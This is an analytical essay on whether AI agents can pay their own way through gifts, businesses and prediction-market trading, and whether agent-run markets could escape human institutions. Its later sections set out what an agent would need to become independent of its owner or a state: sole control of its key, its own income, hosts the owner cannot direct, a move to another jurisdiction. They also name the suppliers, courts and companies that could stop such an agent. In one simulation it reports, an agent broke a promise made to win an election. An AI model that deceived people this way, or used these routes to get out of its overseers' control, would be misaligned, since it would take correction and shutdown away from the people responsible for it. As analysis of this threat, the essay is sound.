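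The best-known example of a rich agent is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on the social network X, built by Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher. It had no shop or clients, but Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, reports that it made millions in cryptocurrency within about a year.

In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin, according to Arkham (2024). That October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, named after a joke religion the bot had been posting about, and sent some of it to the bot's wallet. index.vn reports that another user then encouraged the bot to discuss the coin. It did, people bought the coin, and the price rose. More joke coins followed, and the wallet's holdings were eventually worth about $40 million on paper.

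The bot's holdings, including 1.93 million GOAT, were worth more than $832,000 at one point in the rise, according to IQ.wiki. Such a valuation counts every coin at the latest price, but the price would probably have dropped if the bot had tried to sell them all, since much of the demand depended on the bot's promotion of the coin.

*Goatseus Maximus* reports that other groups also sent coins to the wallet in the hope of a mention, much as companies send free clothes to celebrities. One could call this advertising income, although nobody had agreed to pay for a service and the bot ignored most of these offers. The value came from speculators who hoped to sell at a higher price, and an agent can't count on another such craze to pay next year's server bill.

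It also isn't clear how much the bot did by itself. Arkham describes it as tweeting freely, but according to *Goatseus Maximus*, Ayrey approved its posts before they went live, so he could have blocked the ones that made its fortune grow. Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. Unchained reported on the bot's wish for its own wallet, which suggests that it didn't have one. So the bot never controlled the keys to the fortune.

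Truth Terminal therefore isn't evidence that an agent can cover its costs by working, but it does suggest that an agent might not have to. At $1 an hour, Andreessen's gift alone would pay for more than five years of computing. An agent with a wealthy donor and sole control of its key could keep running for a long time without satisfying Qu and colleagues' condition, and a regulator who watched only for profitable agents would miss it.

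### What would count as proof

To show that an agent supports itself by work, somebody would have to publish its accounts for many months and let an independent auditor check them. A public blockchain shows what entered and left a wallet, but not whether a payment was a sale, a gift or a transfer from the agent's creator. The auditor would have to confirm that the agent had real customers with no stake in the experiment.

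An agent's accounts should list everything it uses at the normal price, including inference that its developer supplies for free. For Andon Market, that would mean subtracting the $20,000 AI bill. Gifts and gains from rising coin prices should be listed separately, because they may keep an agent running but don't show that its work is worth what it costs.

An agent can use human help and still count as paying its own costs if it pays for that help, as human-run companies pay plumbers and accountants. A $60 fee to a technician for fixing the agent's checkout is an ordinary expense, but if its creator fixes it for free, the agent has received a subsidy. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an arrangement close to paid help, in which agents running office vending machines could ask the company to restock the machines or help with orders for a fee. To judge whether such an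 agent covers its costs, an auditor would need to check that the fee reflected the actual cost of the help and count the times people stepped in without being asked.

The less steady an agent's income is, the more months the test should last. Suppose an agent's profit averages $32 a week but typically varies by about $100 from week to week. After four weeks, its average is still uncertain by about $50 either way, so a profitable month is very weak evidence that the agent can cover its costs. The average would be twice as large as the uncertainty, a common rule of thumb for ruling out luck, only after about 39 weeks.

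Even that isn't enough if people hear only about the profitable agents. If 1,000 people each start an agent that has an even chance of making a profit in any month, about 16 will make a profit in each of the first six months by luck alone, and their owners are the most likely to post about it. The auditor should choose the agents before they start trading and report on all of them, including those that close. Andon Labs could do this with Pion by publishing the accounts of every business on the platform and counting the free tokens as a cost.

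## Whether trading on prediction markets could fund an agent

An agent that trades on prediction markets needs an account, some capital and a way to find mispriced contracts, but it doesn't need clients or a shop. It could fund itself this way only if the mispricings were large and frequent enough for its profits after fees to cover its computing costs.

### Accurate forecasts can lose money

A trader profits by disagreeing with the market price and being right. If a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents and the event has a 60 per cent chance, even an agent that knows the exact chance can't expect to gain by buying it. An agent can be right most of the time and still lose money. If it buys such contracts at 95 cents and 90 per cent of them pay out, it loses an average of 5 cents on each.

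*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which training a model to predict more accurately worsened its trading returns. The most accurate version lost 14.8 per cent.

Betting against the market price is also risky because the price reflects what other traders know. When an agent's estimate is far from the price, either the agent or the other traders have missed something. An agent that bets most where it disagrees most will exploit some of the market's worst errors, but it will also bet heavily on many of its own mistakes.

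### Earning 30 dollars a day

Suppose an agent costs $30 a day to run. Each day it finds a contract that costs 60 cents and has a 66 per cent chance of paying a dollar, so it expects to gain 6 cents per contract. To cover its costs it must buy 500 contracts a day, for $300. A fee of 0.6 cents per contract cuts the gain to 5.4 cents, so the agent needs about 556 contracts, which cost about $333 before the fee.

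The agent gets its money back only when the market resolves. If that takes ten days, the agent always has ten days' purchases outstanding, worth about $3,330.

All of this assumes that the agent's estimate is correct. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares forecasts made with and without the market price, found that Google's Gemini moved its forecasts about halfway to the price once it could see it. If the true probability is also halfway between the agent's estimate and the market price, it is 63 per cent in the example, and the gain after the fee is only 2.4 cents.

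| | Contracts a day | Staked a day | Tied up if markets take ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance 66%, no fee | 500 | $300 | $3,000 |
| True chance 66%, fee of 0.6 cents | 556 | $333 | $3,330 |
| True chance 63%, fee of 0.6 cents | 1,250 | $750 | $7,500 |

Even the last row is optimistic, because it assumes the agent can buy 1,250 contracts at 60 cents. Other traders offer limited quantities at each price. If they offer 200 contracts at 60 cents, 200 at 62 and the rest at 64, then 556 contracts cost almost $344. With a true chance of 66 per cent, the expected gain after the fee falls from $30 to about $20. To make up the other $10, the agent would have to find another 730 contracts at 64 cents. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), which tests trading strategies on the blockchain-based market Polymarket, warns that traders often can't buy as many contracts as they want at the displayed price, especially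 in thin markets.

Even if all its estimates are right, the agent can lose money through bad luck. If it puts each day's money on one event, it gains about $219 when it wins and loses about $337 when it doesn't. After thirty such days, there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that its trading has lost money. Spreading each day's stake over ten unrelated events would cut the typical swing by about two-thirds, but the agent would then have to find ten mispriced contracts a day.

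The Kelly criterion, a common rule for sizing bets, maximises long-run growth when the trader knows the true odds. Here it gives a stake of (0.66 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 15 per cent of the agent's capital, ignoring the fee. Traders often bet a quarter of that because their estimates may be wrong. At a quarter of the Kelly stake, the agent would need about $8,900 in capital to bet $333 on one event.

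### Where the winnings come from

Participants on Polymarket trade with one another, not against the platform (*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, 2026). *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) describes how their bids fund the contracts. If one trader bids 60 cents for YES and another bids 40 cents for NO, the exchange takes the combined dollar, creates one contract of each kind, and eventually pays the dollar to whoever was right.

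If the true chance is 66 per cent, the first trader has an expected gain of 6 cents and the second an expected loss of 6 cents. If the platform charges each of them 0.6 cents, the gain falls to 5.4 cents and the loss rises to 6.6. Traders can therefore win only what other traders lose, minus fees and plus any subsidy.

Some prediction markets subsidise traders. Polymarket has an official rewards programme for traders who post offers for others to accept, according to *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026). Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker whose sponsor accepts a limited loss in return for a useful forecast. An agent funded by such subsidies would in effect be selling information to the sponsor.

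Without large subsidies, other traders' losses limit how many agents could support themselves this way. If losing traders lost $100 million a year, and the platform took $30 million in fees and paid back $10 million in rewards, $80 million would be left for the winners. At $30 a day each, that would support at most about 7,300 agents, and only if people and hedge funds won none of it.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) shows who has made money in the election markets on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. People who made a single trade lost 55.9 per cent of the money they traded. The paper compares such a trade to a vote cast with money. Only the group with more than 5,000 trades made a profit, 1.5 per cent after fees. This group made up 0.2 per cent of users and 78.7 per cent of the volume.

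Software can easily make 5,000 trades, but frequent trading may result from success as much as cause it, since people who lose tend to stop. At 1.5 per cent, an agent would have to trade $2,000 a day to earn $30. The agent in the example earns about six times as much per dollar, so it is a much better trader than the average member of the only profitable group.

Better AI could also make this income harder to earn. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen, expects AI systems to dominate consumer prediction markets soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If casual traders then stopped trading, the remaining agents would mostly be trying to win money from one another.

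### How good the forecasts are

AI forecasting has improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, for the first time, one AI system ranked above the median forecast of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on questions from prediction platforms.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, cautioned before the final result that such tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so one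 result depends partly on luck, but the ForecastBench finding is consistent with this one.

Specialised systems produced these results. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose models about six months behind them. An agent could rent such a model and soon forecast as well as today's best forecasters, but so could everybody else, and market prices would come to reflect the model's forecasts. Even matching superforecasters doesn't guarantee a profit. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called Prophet Arena, in which leading models gave probabilities about as good as the market's and still lost money.

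### The same forecasts under five trading rules

Wang and colleagues built an agent, Raven-Agent, that trades on Polymarket. They then used its archived forecasts to calculate what five trading rules would have earned. They assumed each contract was held until its market resolved, and valued contracts in unresolved markets at the current price.

| Trading rule | Trades | Total stake | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
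| Bet $10 whenever the forecast is above the price | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Bet more where the disagreement is larger | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| Bet $10 only if the disagreement exceeds five percentage points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| Bet $10 after filtering out stale data, low confidence and thin markets | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Use the same filters and a quarter of the Kelly bet | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

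The second row is what one would expect if the agent was often wrong when it disagreed most with the market. In one large disagreement in the archive, on 20 March 2026, the market gave oil a 65.4 per cent chance of reaching $100 by the end of the month. The agent gave it 18 per cent, although it noted that it had little outside news, and proposed betting 18 per cent of its capital on NO.

The return in the last row is encouraging, and it doesn't depend on any single trade, since it stays between 12.7 and 19.0 per cent whichever one is left out. But the forecasts were poor. Wang and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25, while the full archive scored 0.329 and the 42 selected trades scored 0.258. Forecasts that bad seem unlikely to support a lasting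 profit. With 90 earlier trades added and $10 staked on each, the return was 5.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.5 to +16.1.

Raven-Agent has also traded with real money. Its live account showed a profit of $53.92 after 20 predictions, which would pay for less than two days of computing at $30 a day. All seven of its open positions were bets that something would not happen. Such bets often win a little and occasionally lose a lot, so a short record can make them look safer than they are.

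### Trading with real money

In the largest live test in prediction markets, six models each started with $10,000 and traded on Kalshi for 57 days from January to March 2026. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0 to 30.8 per cent, not counting the cost of running the models.

At least 71 per cent of each model's settled positions were in weather markets, so this was mostly a test of weather forecasting. The models also paid the spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell, which was often 2 to 5 cents. That could use up most of the 6-cent gain in the example if the agent sold before the market resolved. Many orders never went through because nobody would take the other side.

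One of the models, an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20, was up 15.5 per cent on 6 February and would have looked successful if the test had lasted only 25 days. Five days later it lost 9 per cent of its account in a few hours, when several related bets went against it at once, and it finished the test down 20.0 per cent.

The same models lost only 1.1 per cent on average on Polymarket over four weeks, but they made far fewer trades there, and one made none. Zhang and colleagues also ran newer models with simulated money for three days. The best gained 6.02 per cent on Polymarket, but three days is too short to show much, and simulated orders always find a buyer or seller. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) notes that many tests of trading agents make the same assumption.

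Those models are now old, but newer ones haven't clearly done better. *ForecastGym* took forecasts that GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had made without seeing the market price, and turned them into 214 to 278 trades per model. When the trades were held until the market resolved, the models lost between 3.7 and 5.7 cents per dollar staked. These estimates are so uncertain that any of the models' true returns could be positive. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 23.7 cents to a gain of 18.8.

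*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) reports a more positive result. It derives betting strategies from theory, tests them on thousands of AI-generated forecasts, and then describes a month-long trial in which an agent traded on Kalshi with real money. It calls the agent's return after spreads and fees "very encouraging". This suggests that careful betting rules can make a profit, but one agent's month of trading can't show that the profit will last.

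Agents have struggled in other markets too. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed 3,505 agents that traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for 21 days, and found no sign that the agents could predict which way prices would move. In *AI-Trader* (2025), Fan, Yang and colleagues had six models trade stocks and cryptocurrency. Most had poor returns and weak risk management.

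### Winners' stories

The best results come from people with something to sell. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has a Kalshi portfolio that began at $100,000 and grew by 6 per cent between June and early September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. That is about $65 a day, or twice what it costs to run the agent in the example. At the same rate of return, an agent would need about $46,000 of capital to earn $30 a day. That growth doesn't account for what FutureSearch spent on computing or staff.

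Theo Summer, another co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Hindustan Times ranks this as the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. He multiplied his money by about 55,000. A trader making fair bets has at most about a one in 55,000 chance of doing that, so if a million people tried, up to about 18 would succeed by luck alone.

Summer may still have had a real advantage, since a trader with one is much more likely to end up on such a list than a trader without one. But we can't tell from the result how large his advantage was, and an agent couldn't count on repeating it. A $35 bet also barely moves a price, whereas someone with a million dollars would quickly use up the best offers in most small markets.

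Valory makes more modest claims for its agent Polystrat. Users own their copies of the agent, which trade for them on Polymarket. According to *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, Valory says that Polystrat made more than 4,200 trades in about a month, that its best trade returned 376 per cent, and that over 37 per cent of the agents were in profit, more than double the share of human traders.

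Anyone who buys a contract at 21 cents that then pays a dollar makes a return of 376 per cent. If the price is accurate, about one in five such contracts should pay out, so 4,200 trades should include a few returns like this. The share of agents in profit also leaves out how much each agent won or lost. If 37 agents gained $5 each and 63 lost $10 each, Valory could report the same share in profit even though the group lost $445.

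Valory's chief executive, David Minarsch, thinks agents could profit in small, obscure markets that people don't bother to research. He may well be right that prices there are less accurate. But an agent can win only what others have bet, so even a perfect forecaster can't take more than $200 from a market with $200 on the losing side. To fund itself, an agent would have to find many such markets and spend very little on researching each.

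Selective reporting distorts trading records, as it does the records of agent-run businesses. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a study of stock trading, points out that anyone who tries many agents and prompts will find some that look good by chance.

### Arbitrage without forecasting

An agent might not need to forecast if it can profit from arbitrage, which means buying a combination of contracts that must pay more than it costs. If three candidates are standing in an election, exactly one will win, so a set of YES contracts on all three is certain to pay a dollar. A trader who buys the set for 95 cents makes 5 cents whoever wins.

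Saguillo and colleagues estimated that traders on Polymarket made about $39.6 million this way in markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. The most successful account made about $2 million from 4,049 trades, and the top ten together made about $8.2 million. Several traded so often that they looked like bots. The estimate leaves out fees because Polymarket charged no per-trade fees at the time.

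*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) used stricter rules and found only $291,424 for the same period. Most of the difference comes from what each study counts. Saguillo and colleagues grouped all of a trader's purchases within about an hour. A trader who buys YES at 40 cents, sees good news and then buys NO at 45 cents has locked in 15 cents, but bad news between the two purchases could have caused her a loss. Their method can count this as arbitrage, though it is closer to ordinary trading.

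Gebele and colleagues counted a profit only if the trader bought the whole set within ten minutes, or bought the contracts within about ten seconds of using a Polymarket function that converts some sets into cash before the event is decided. They also left out profits from buying YES and NO on the same outcome, which made up $10.6 million of the larger figure. Polymarket treats an offer to buy YES at 60 cents as an offer to sell NO at 40, so the two prices should always match. Gebele and colleagues found only 20 isolated mismatches in a week of data.

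The smaller figure is therefore a better guide to what an agent could earn without taking risks, though it may miss some slower arbitrage. Even this income is shrinking. The median profit on a conversion was about a dollar until July 2024 but had fallen to about 8 cents by early 2026. At that rate, an agent would need 375 typical conversions a day to earn $30. A few accounts made most of the money.

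Some pricing gaps last much longer. Of the 624 that Gebele and colleagues observed in spring 2026, 366 stayed open for more than 50 minutes. Nearly all the gaps were of a kind that Polymarket's function can't convert, so a trader would have to wait for the event to be decided. A sure gain of one cent on a dollar isn't attractive if it ties up the dollar for six months.

### Fees against fast bots

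In January 2026 Polymarket began charging fees in its fifteen-minute cryptocurrency markets. Fast bots could detect a move in bitcoin's price on another exchange and buy contracts before the odds adjusted. A fee discourages this because such bots make very little on each contract. A bot that gains 1 cent per contract would lose money if the fee were 1.5 cents. The agent in the example would still keep 4.5 of its 6 cents, but it would have to buy 667 contracts a day instead of 500 to earn the same amount.

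Fees can also hurt slower agents. In one analysis in *AlphaOpsBench*, a 1 per cent fee made a strategy's median return negative, although its average return was still positive. A few large wins kept the average up, and an agent with little capital might run out of money before it had a large win.

### Trading in a customer's account

The agents that ordinary investors can now use don't have to cover their own costs. In September 2026 Public, an American investing app, began letting customers use AI agents to trade on the prediction market Kalshi, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*. A customer describes a strategy, and the agent turns it into rules, such as buying a contract when its odds reach a set level. The customer must approve the rules, and the agent can't trade outside them.

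The agent trades under authority delegated by a customer, so any winnings or losses are the customer's. It has no capital of its own, and someone else pays for its computing whether its trades win or lose.

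## Whether markets run by agents would still depend on human institutions

An agent that trades in a customer's account depends on the customer, the investing app and the exchange. A group of agents might try to do without all three by running its own market. Some agents would write the questions to bet on, others would put up the money and trade, and others would decide who had won. They would pay for their computing out of their winnings and use the market's prices to guide what they bought next. In the boldest version, the group would need nothing from banks, regulators or courts.

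Software already does most of these jobs on a small scale. Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* describes agents on the company's blockchain that create markets, trade in them, supply probabilities and settle the results. Gnosis reports more than 361 daily active agents and more than 8.2 million transactions, with "minimal human input". This is the company's account of its own product. The transaction count also doesn't measure income, since two agents can pass the same dollar back and forth repeatedly.

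### Using prices to make decisions

The idea that prices could direct spending comes from two proposals designed for people. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, calls his "info finance". In extracts published in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), he explains that the designer starts with a fact somebody wants to know, then builds a market that rewards traders for revealing it. Traders bet, and anyone can read the resulting price.

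In *Futarchy*, Robin Hanson suggests letting betting markets choose policies. Under futarchy, a proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would raise national welfare. Elected representatives would define welfare and measure it afterwards.

Blockworks gives the simpler example of a board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. The board opens two markets in the company's future share price, one for the case where she goes and one for the case where she stays. If traders expect $52 if she goes and $48 if she stays, the board dismisses her. It can then cancel the bets in the market for her staying and return the money, because nobody will know what the share price would have been if she had stayed.

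Such prices can mislead. Suppose traders think the board will dismiss her only if a scandal comes out. Because of the scandal, they will expect a low share price if she goes, even if dismissing her would help the company. The problem is smaller if the board binds itself in advance to follow the price.

A group of agents could use futarchy to decide whether to rent faster servers, with one market for each choice and the group's bank balance in 90 days as the measure of success. But futarchy doesn't determine what counts as success. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson says he would change how governments gather information and leave the choice of values alone. Without voters to set a goal for them, agents would have to choose one themselves or keep the one their creators gave them.

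### Why agents might make small markets work

*How AI will save prediction markets* explains why the useful markets that Hanson and Buterin hoped for are still rare. Some people trade because they are well informed, some because they enjoy gambling, and a few because they want protection against a risk. People saving for retirement stay away because the average trader can't gain. Gamblers would rather bet on football than on clinical trials, and informed traders go to the markets where gamblers put their money.

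Informed traders also have little reason to bet against each other. If two perfectly rational traders each know that the other is rational, each will treat an offer to bet as evidence that the other knows something they don't. Economists call the formal version of this the no-trade theorem.

Someone who wants a forecast can pay a subsidy to attract informed traders to a market, but this makes sense only if the forecast is worth more to them than the subsidy. Suppose Ana would pay $15 to know whether the council will cancel the street festival for which she is printing posters. A professional analyst wouldn't research the question for less than $300, so the market never opens. An agent might do the research for $2 of computing. Buterin expects AI to produce fairly good forecasts even in markets with $10 of trading.

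This is a convincing argument that agents could make small markets cheaper, but it isn't an argument for independent agents. One advantage the article cites is that people can force agents to take part in markets that nobody finds interesting, but an independent agent could refuse. The article also leaves open what would happen if agents were the only traders.

### Whether agents' trades combine what they know

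Prices can guide the group's spending only if they reflect what its members know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether they do, using teams of three agents. In each market, the agents traded on whether a company would make more than a million in profit. The outcome depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in a certain country would pass a million. No agent knew all three facts, but together they knew enough to be certain of the outcome.

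The agents took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds, and each could see the earlier trades. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, took the other side of every trade, so no agent had to wait for a partner.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with twelve teams drawn from eight models. In April he ran another 576 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price came within ten percentage points of the truth.

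| The answer is Yes if | The actual facts | Each agent sees | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two facts are Yes | All three are Yes | One fact | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| All three facts are Yes | Two are Yes | One fact | 86.8% | 100% |
| All three facts are Yes | All three are Yes | One fact | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Exactly two facts are Yes | All three are Yes | Two facts | 22.2% | 16.7% |

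The second puzzle is easier than the third because one agent sees the No and immediately knows the answer. The last puzzle is hard because every agent sees two Yeses and can't tell whether the remaining fact makes it three. The first two agents should therefore set the price at 50 per cent, but the third can work out the answer from what they did:

- If the first agent had seen two Nos, it would have moved the price to zero. At least one of its facts must be a Yes.
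- The second agent can see the fact that is hidden from the third. If that fact were a No, the second agent could have worked out everything and moved the price to zero or 100.
- It left the price at 50, so the hidden fact is a Yes. All three facts are Yes, and the answer is No.

The April agents rarely managed this. Two-thirds of their markets on the last puzzle ended near 50 per cent. They were confidently wrong in 10.4 per cent of these markets, compared with 30.3 per cent for all the January teams. Fewer such errors would save a group from some bad purchases, but a price of 50 per cent doesn't help it choose between two servers.

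People also struggle with more than about two steps of this kind of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that agents are worse than human traders. Stronger models released since April may solve the last puzzle. Prices were no more accurate when Galanis let the agents post public comments. These comments averaged 40 words, while the agents' private notes averaged 83.5.

### Whether agents start to trade without instructions

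A market also needs agents that have a reason to exchange things. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six agents at a time into small simulated worlds and gave them no strategy for dealing with one another. The agents ran on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and dropped out when it had none left. Agents could talk, vote and give each other energy. They could gain more by solving three cybersecurity puzzles each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checked the answers.

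In one world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages and held elections but never gave each other any energy. In the 12 main worlds, which had puzzles and lasted up to 25 days, agents made 86 energy transfers, some of them loans. Of these transfers, 34 went to agents that didn't have enough energy for the next daily charge, and 30 of the recipients survived it. In four other worlds, where energy had no effect on survival, agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy did affect survival.

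This suggests that agents exchange things when they have something to produce and something to lose. The evidence about worlds without work is weak, though, because there was only one, and agents in two of the 12 main worlds transferred nothing even though they had work.

In half of the main worlds, the winner of an election decided who got the puzzles, while in the other half the system assigned them at random. Agents became more unequal when the winner decided, but work went unassigned on fewer days. One agent won the vote after promising a supporter a puzzle, then gave the puzzles to others and later admitted breaking its promise.

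The agents didn't earn enough to support themselves. In the main worlds, they earned 944 units in total, while their daily charges and model calls came to about 3,840 at the stated prices. They relied mostly on what Zhang and Shang had given them at the start, and the average agent lasted 11 days.

Neither experiment shows whether such an economy would survive outside a simulation. The researchers supplied the starting money, wrote the rules and arranged the computing. Nobody could counterfeit the energy, freeze an account or dispute a result in court. The researchers also gave the puzzles their value, whereas a real agent has to find a customer who wants its work. The models had learned from a great deal of human writing about loans and elections, so they may have been imitating people even without instructions.

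### Why a closed market runs out of money

Transfers between the simulated agents never increased the group's total energy, which grew only when a program outside the group accepted a solution to a puzzle. Similarly, trading in a prediction market with no outside money can't increase the total amount staked. If ten agents stake $100 each, they can share at most $1,000, however good their forecasts are.

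If each of the ten agents spends $2 a day on computing, the group pays its suppliers $20 a day, and its money lasts only 50 days even without trading fees. A good forecaster can last longer by winning the others' stakes, but the others will then run out sooner. Better prices might help the agents choose a cheaper host, which would make the money last longer but wouldn't bring in any more.

Galanis's traders could make money as a group because the market maker was outside the group. Their total profit depended only on the starting price, the final price and the answer. If they moved the price of the winning contract from 50 pence to nearly a pound, they gained about £69 between them. In theory, each trader would gain an average of £25 across all the markets, but the January agents lost an average of £46 each because they often moved the price the wrong way. A sponsor's subsidy therefore supports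 only agents that trade well enough to earn it.

Other outside money has to come from people who lose their bets or buy forecasts. There are plenty of losing gamblers. Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, estimates in Asterisk (2026) that sport makes up roughly 90 per cent of trading on Kalshi. But these gamblers use ordinary apps and bank accounts, so agents have to trade on the same platforms to win their money.

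Buyers of forecasts are harder to find. Schwarz examined about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and judged only 6,797 potentially useful. When Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the average market attracted $8,000, and no hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted the forecasts. Metaculus, where Schwarz used to work, has published well-calibrated forecasts for more than ten years with little effect on institutions.

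Even buyers who want a forecast may not want a market. Schwarz expects many people to prefer asking a chatbot, which can explain its reasoning and answer further questions. He has an interest in this conclusion because his company sells AI forecasts. But commenters on *How AI will save prediction markets* similarly suggest that once AI systems forecast better than people, it may be easier to ask several of them and combine the answers. The buyer's money would then go to the companies that provide the models instead of to trading agents.

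A market is still useful when the buyer doesn't know who has the information, because it offers a reward to anyone who has it. Independent agents would benefit from this only if they knew things the buyer's own model couldn't find out.

### Who could refuse to serve the agents

Suppose the group did find enough outside income. It would still need suppliers, and some of them would be easier to replace than others.

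Agents would probably hold stablecoins, because computing companies mostly charge in ordinary currency. A stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze the tokens at an address, and it can refuse to exchange them for dollars. Ether, Ethereum's own currency, has no issuer to do either, but its price moves a lot. If an agent doubled its ether by trading while the price fell by 60 per cent, it would have 20 per cent less to spend on servers. Delphi Labs' *Prediction Markets Betting* reports that ether's volatility and high network fees made it hard for Augur, an early prediction market on Ethereum, to attract money. An agent that wanted to change its ether into dollars would also usually need an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

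Regulators can refuse to license an exchange, and a licensed exchange can refuse an agent. Kalshi has federal approval, but according to *How AI will save prediction markets*, a Nevada court banned its sports contracts and Arizona filed 20 criminal charges against it. *Prediction markets*, a guide for Ethereum users, notes that many platforms block people in certain countries.

Agents could instead run the market as a program on a blockchain that accepts anyone with a key. The program would work without a licence, though it might be illegal. The authorities could prosecute people who promoted it or built its website. If this scared off the public, the agents would be left with a closed market.

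On most platforms, someone with authority decides disputed facts. Augur instead relied on holders of its token, who staked their tokens on the results they reported, according to Alea Research. Agents could hold such tokens, so they could run the procedure themselves.

The procedure is safe only while honest reporting is more profitable than false reporting. Suppose the tokens are worth $1 million in total and a simple majority decides the result. Somebody could buy 51 per cent for about $510,000, falsely report the result of a market that holds $2 million, and make a profit even if the tokens became worthless. If the same few agents traded in the market and held the tokens, they wouldn't have to buy any.

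Even honest agents would usually have to look up the answer to settle a prediction. Whether a bill has passed depends on a legislature, and last month's unemployment rate comes from a statistics office. These bodies publish their results for everyone, so they can't easily exclude agents, but agents have no substitute for them. Agents could settle questions about computers more independently, such as how many transactions a blockchain processed today. Seer's *AI Markets* proposes markets that would run too fast for people to join, and discusses predictions such as whether somebody will click on an advertisement. The website showing the advertisement would normally hold the record of the click, so traders would have to trust its owner.

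Six of the eight models in Galanis's January markets ran on their developers' servers, and a developer can close an agent's account or withdraw the model. The other two were small versions of Gemma and Qwen with open weights, which anyone can download. Galanis ran them on a local computer, and they were among the three weakest models he tested. Larger open models are much better but need more expensive hardware.

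Nobody can take back weights that an agent has already copied, but a company decides whether to release the next version. An agent with an old model could lose its income even if its forecasts stayed as good as before. Galanis found that traders earned more when their own model scored higher on a general intelligence index and less when the average score in their market was higher. His estimates imply that if a trader's two rivals both switched to a model that scored ten points higher, that trader would earn about £73 less per market. This is an association in simulated markets, so the exact figure means little, but agents probably would depend on new models.

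Agents still depend on people for hosting and electricity. A cloud company can end an agent's contract, and a power company can cut off its data center. An agent that keeps copies with several hosts is harder for any one of them to stop. Agents could rent computers from strangers through a blockchain marketplace, but somebody would still have to own the machines and replace failed disks. An agent that bought solar panels would need people to install them and a human or company to hold title to the panels and the land. Today, no group of agents runs a power supply without people.

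Escrow and bonds can replace a court only where a program controls the assets. If a host takes a year's rent in advance and then wipes the server, an agent with no principal can't sue to recover the money.

Courts still have power over an agent that never uses them, because a judge can give orders to its stablecoin issuer and its hosting provider. To escape such orders, agents would need suppliers that no court could reach, but courts can fairly easily reach anyone who has a building, a bank account or a family.

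### Independence from whom

An agent is independent of its owner if the owner can't stop it by withdrawing money or permission. It can be independent in this sense even if all its suppliers are human companies. To be independent, it needs sole control of its key, enough income to pay its bills, and a host that doesn't take orders from the owner. Prediction markets could provide some of this income, although agents' trading records so far give little reason to expect it to last.

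It would be harder for agents to become independent of a single state. If the United States banned markets run by agents, the agents could look for a host and an exchange in a country that wanted their business, as Argentina's government does. Moving the servers wouldn't be enough if the agents still held stablecoins from an American issuer. They would have to replace every supplier that obeyed American law. They would then depend on the new country, which could raise their taxes or decide to stop hosting them.

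To be independent of all human institutions, agents would have to make their own chips, generate and repair their own power supply, train their own successors, and defend all of this without police or courts. Prediction markets do almost nothing to help agents gain these abilities. An agent that wins a million dollars can buy more computers, but only from people who accept the dollars and agree to deliver.

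An agent can depend on people without any particular person controlling it. Ana depends on farmers for her food, but no farmer can tell her how to run her print shop, because she can buy from another. An agent with fifty possible suppliers for everything it needs would have similar freedom. If it can use only two stablecoins and three good models, a few companies could stop it by acting together, and a government that wanted to stop it would know which companies to approach.

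## Whether agent markets would concentrate wealth and weaken human control

If agents earn a great deal of money, that wealth could become concentrated among the people who own the best agents, or among agents that keep what they earn. These outcomes have different causes, and a remedy for one doesn't always work on the other, though people who warn about inequality often don't distinguish between them.

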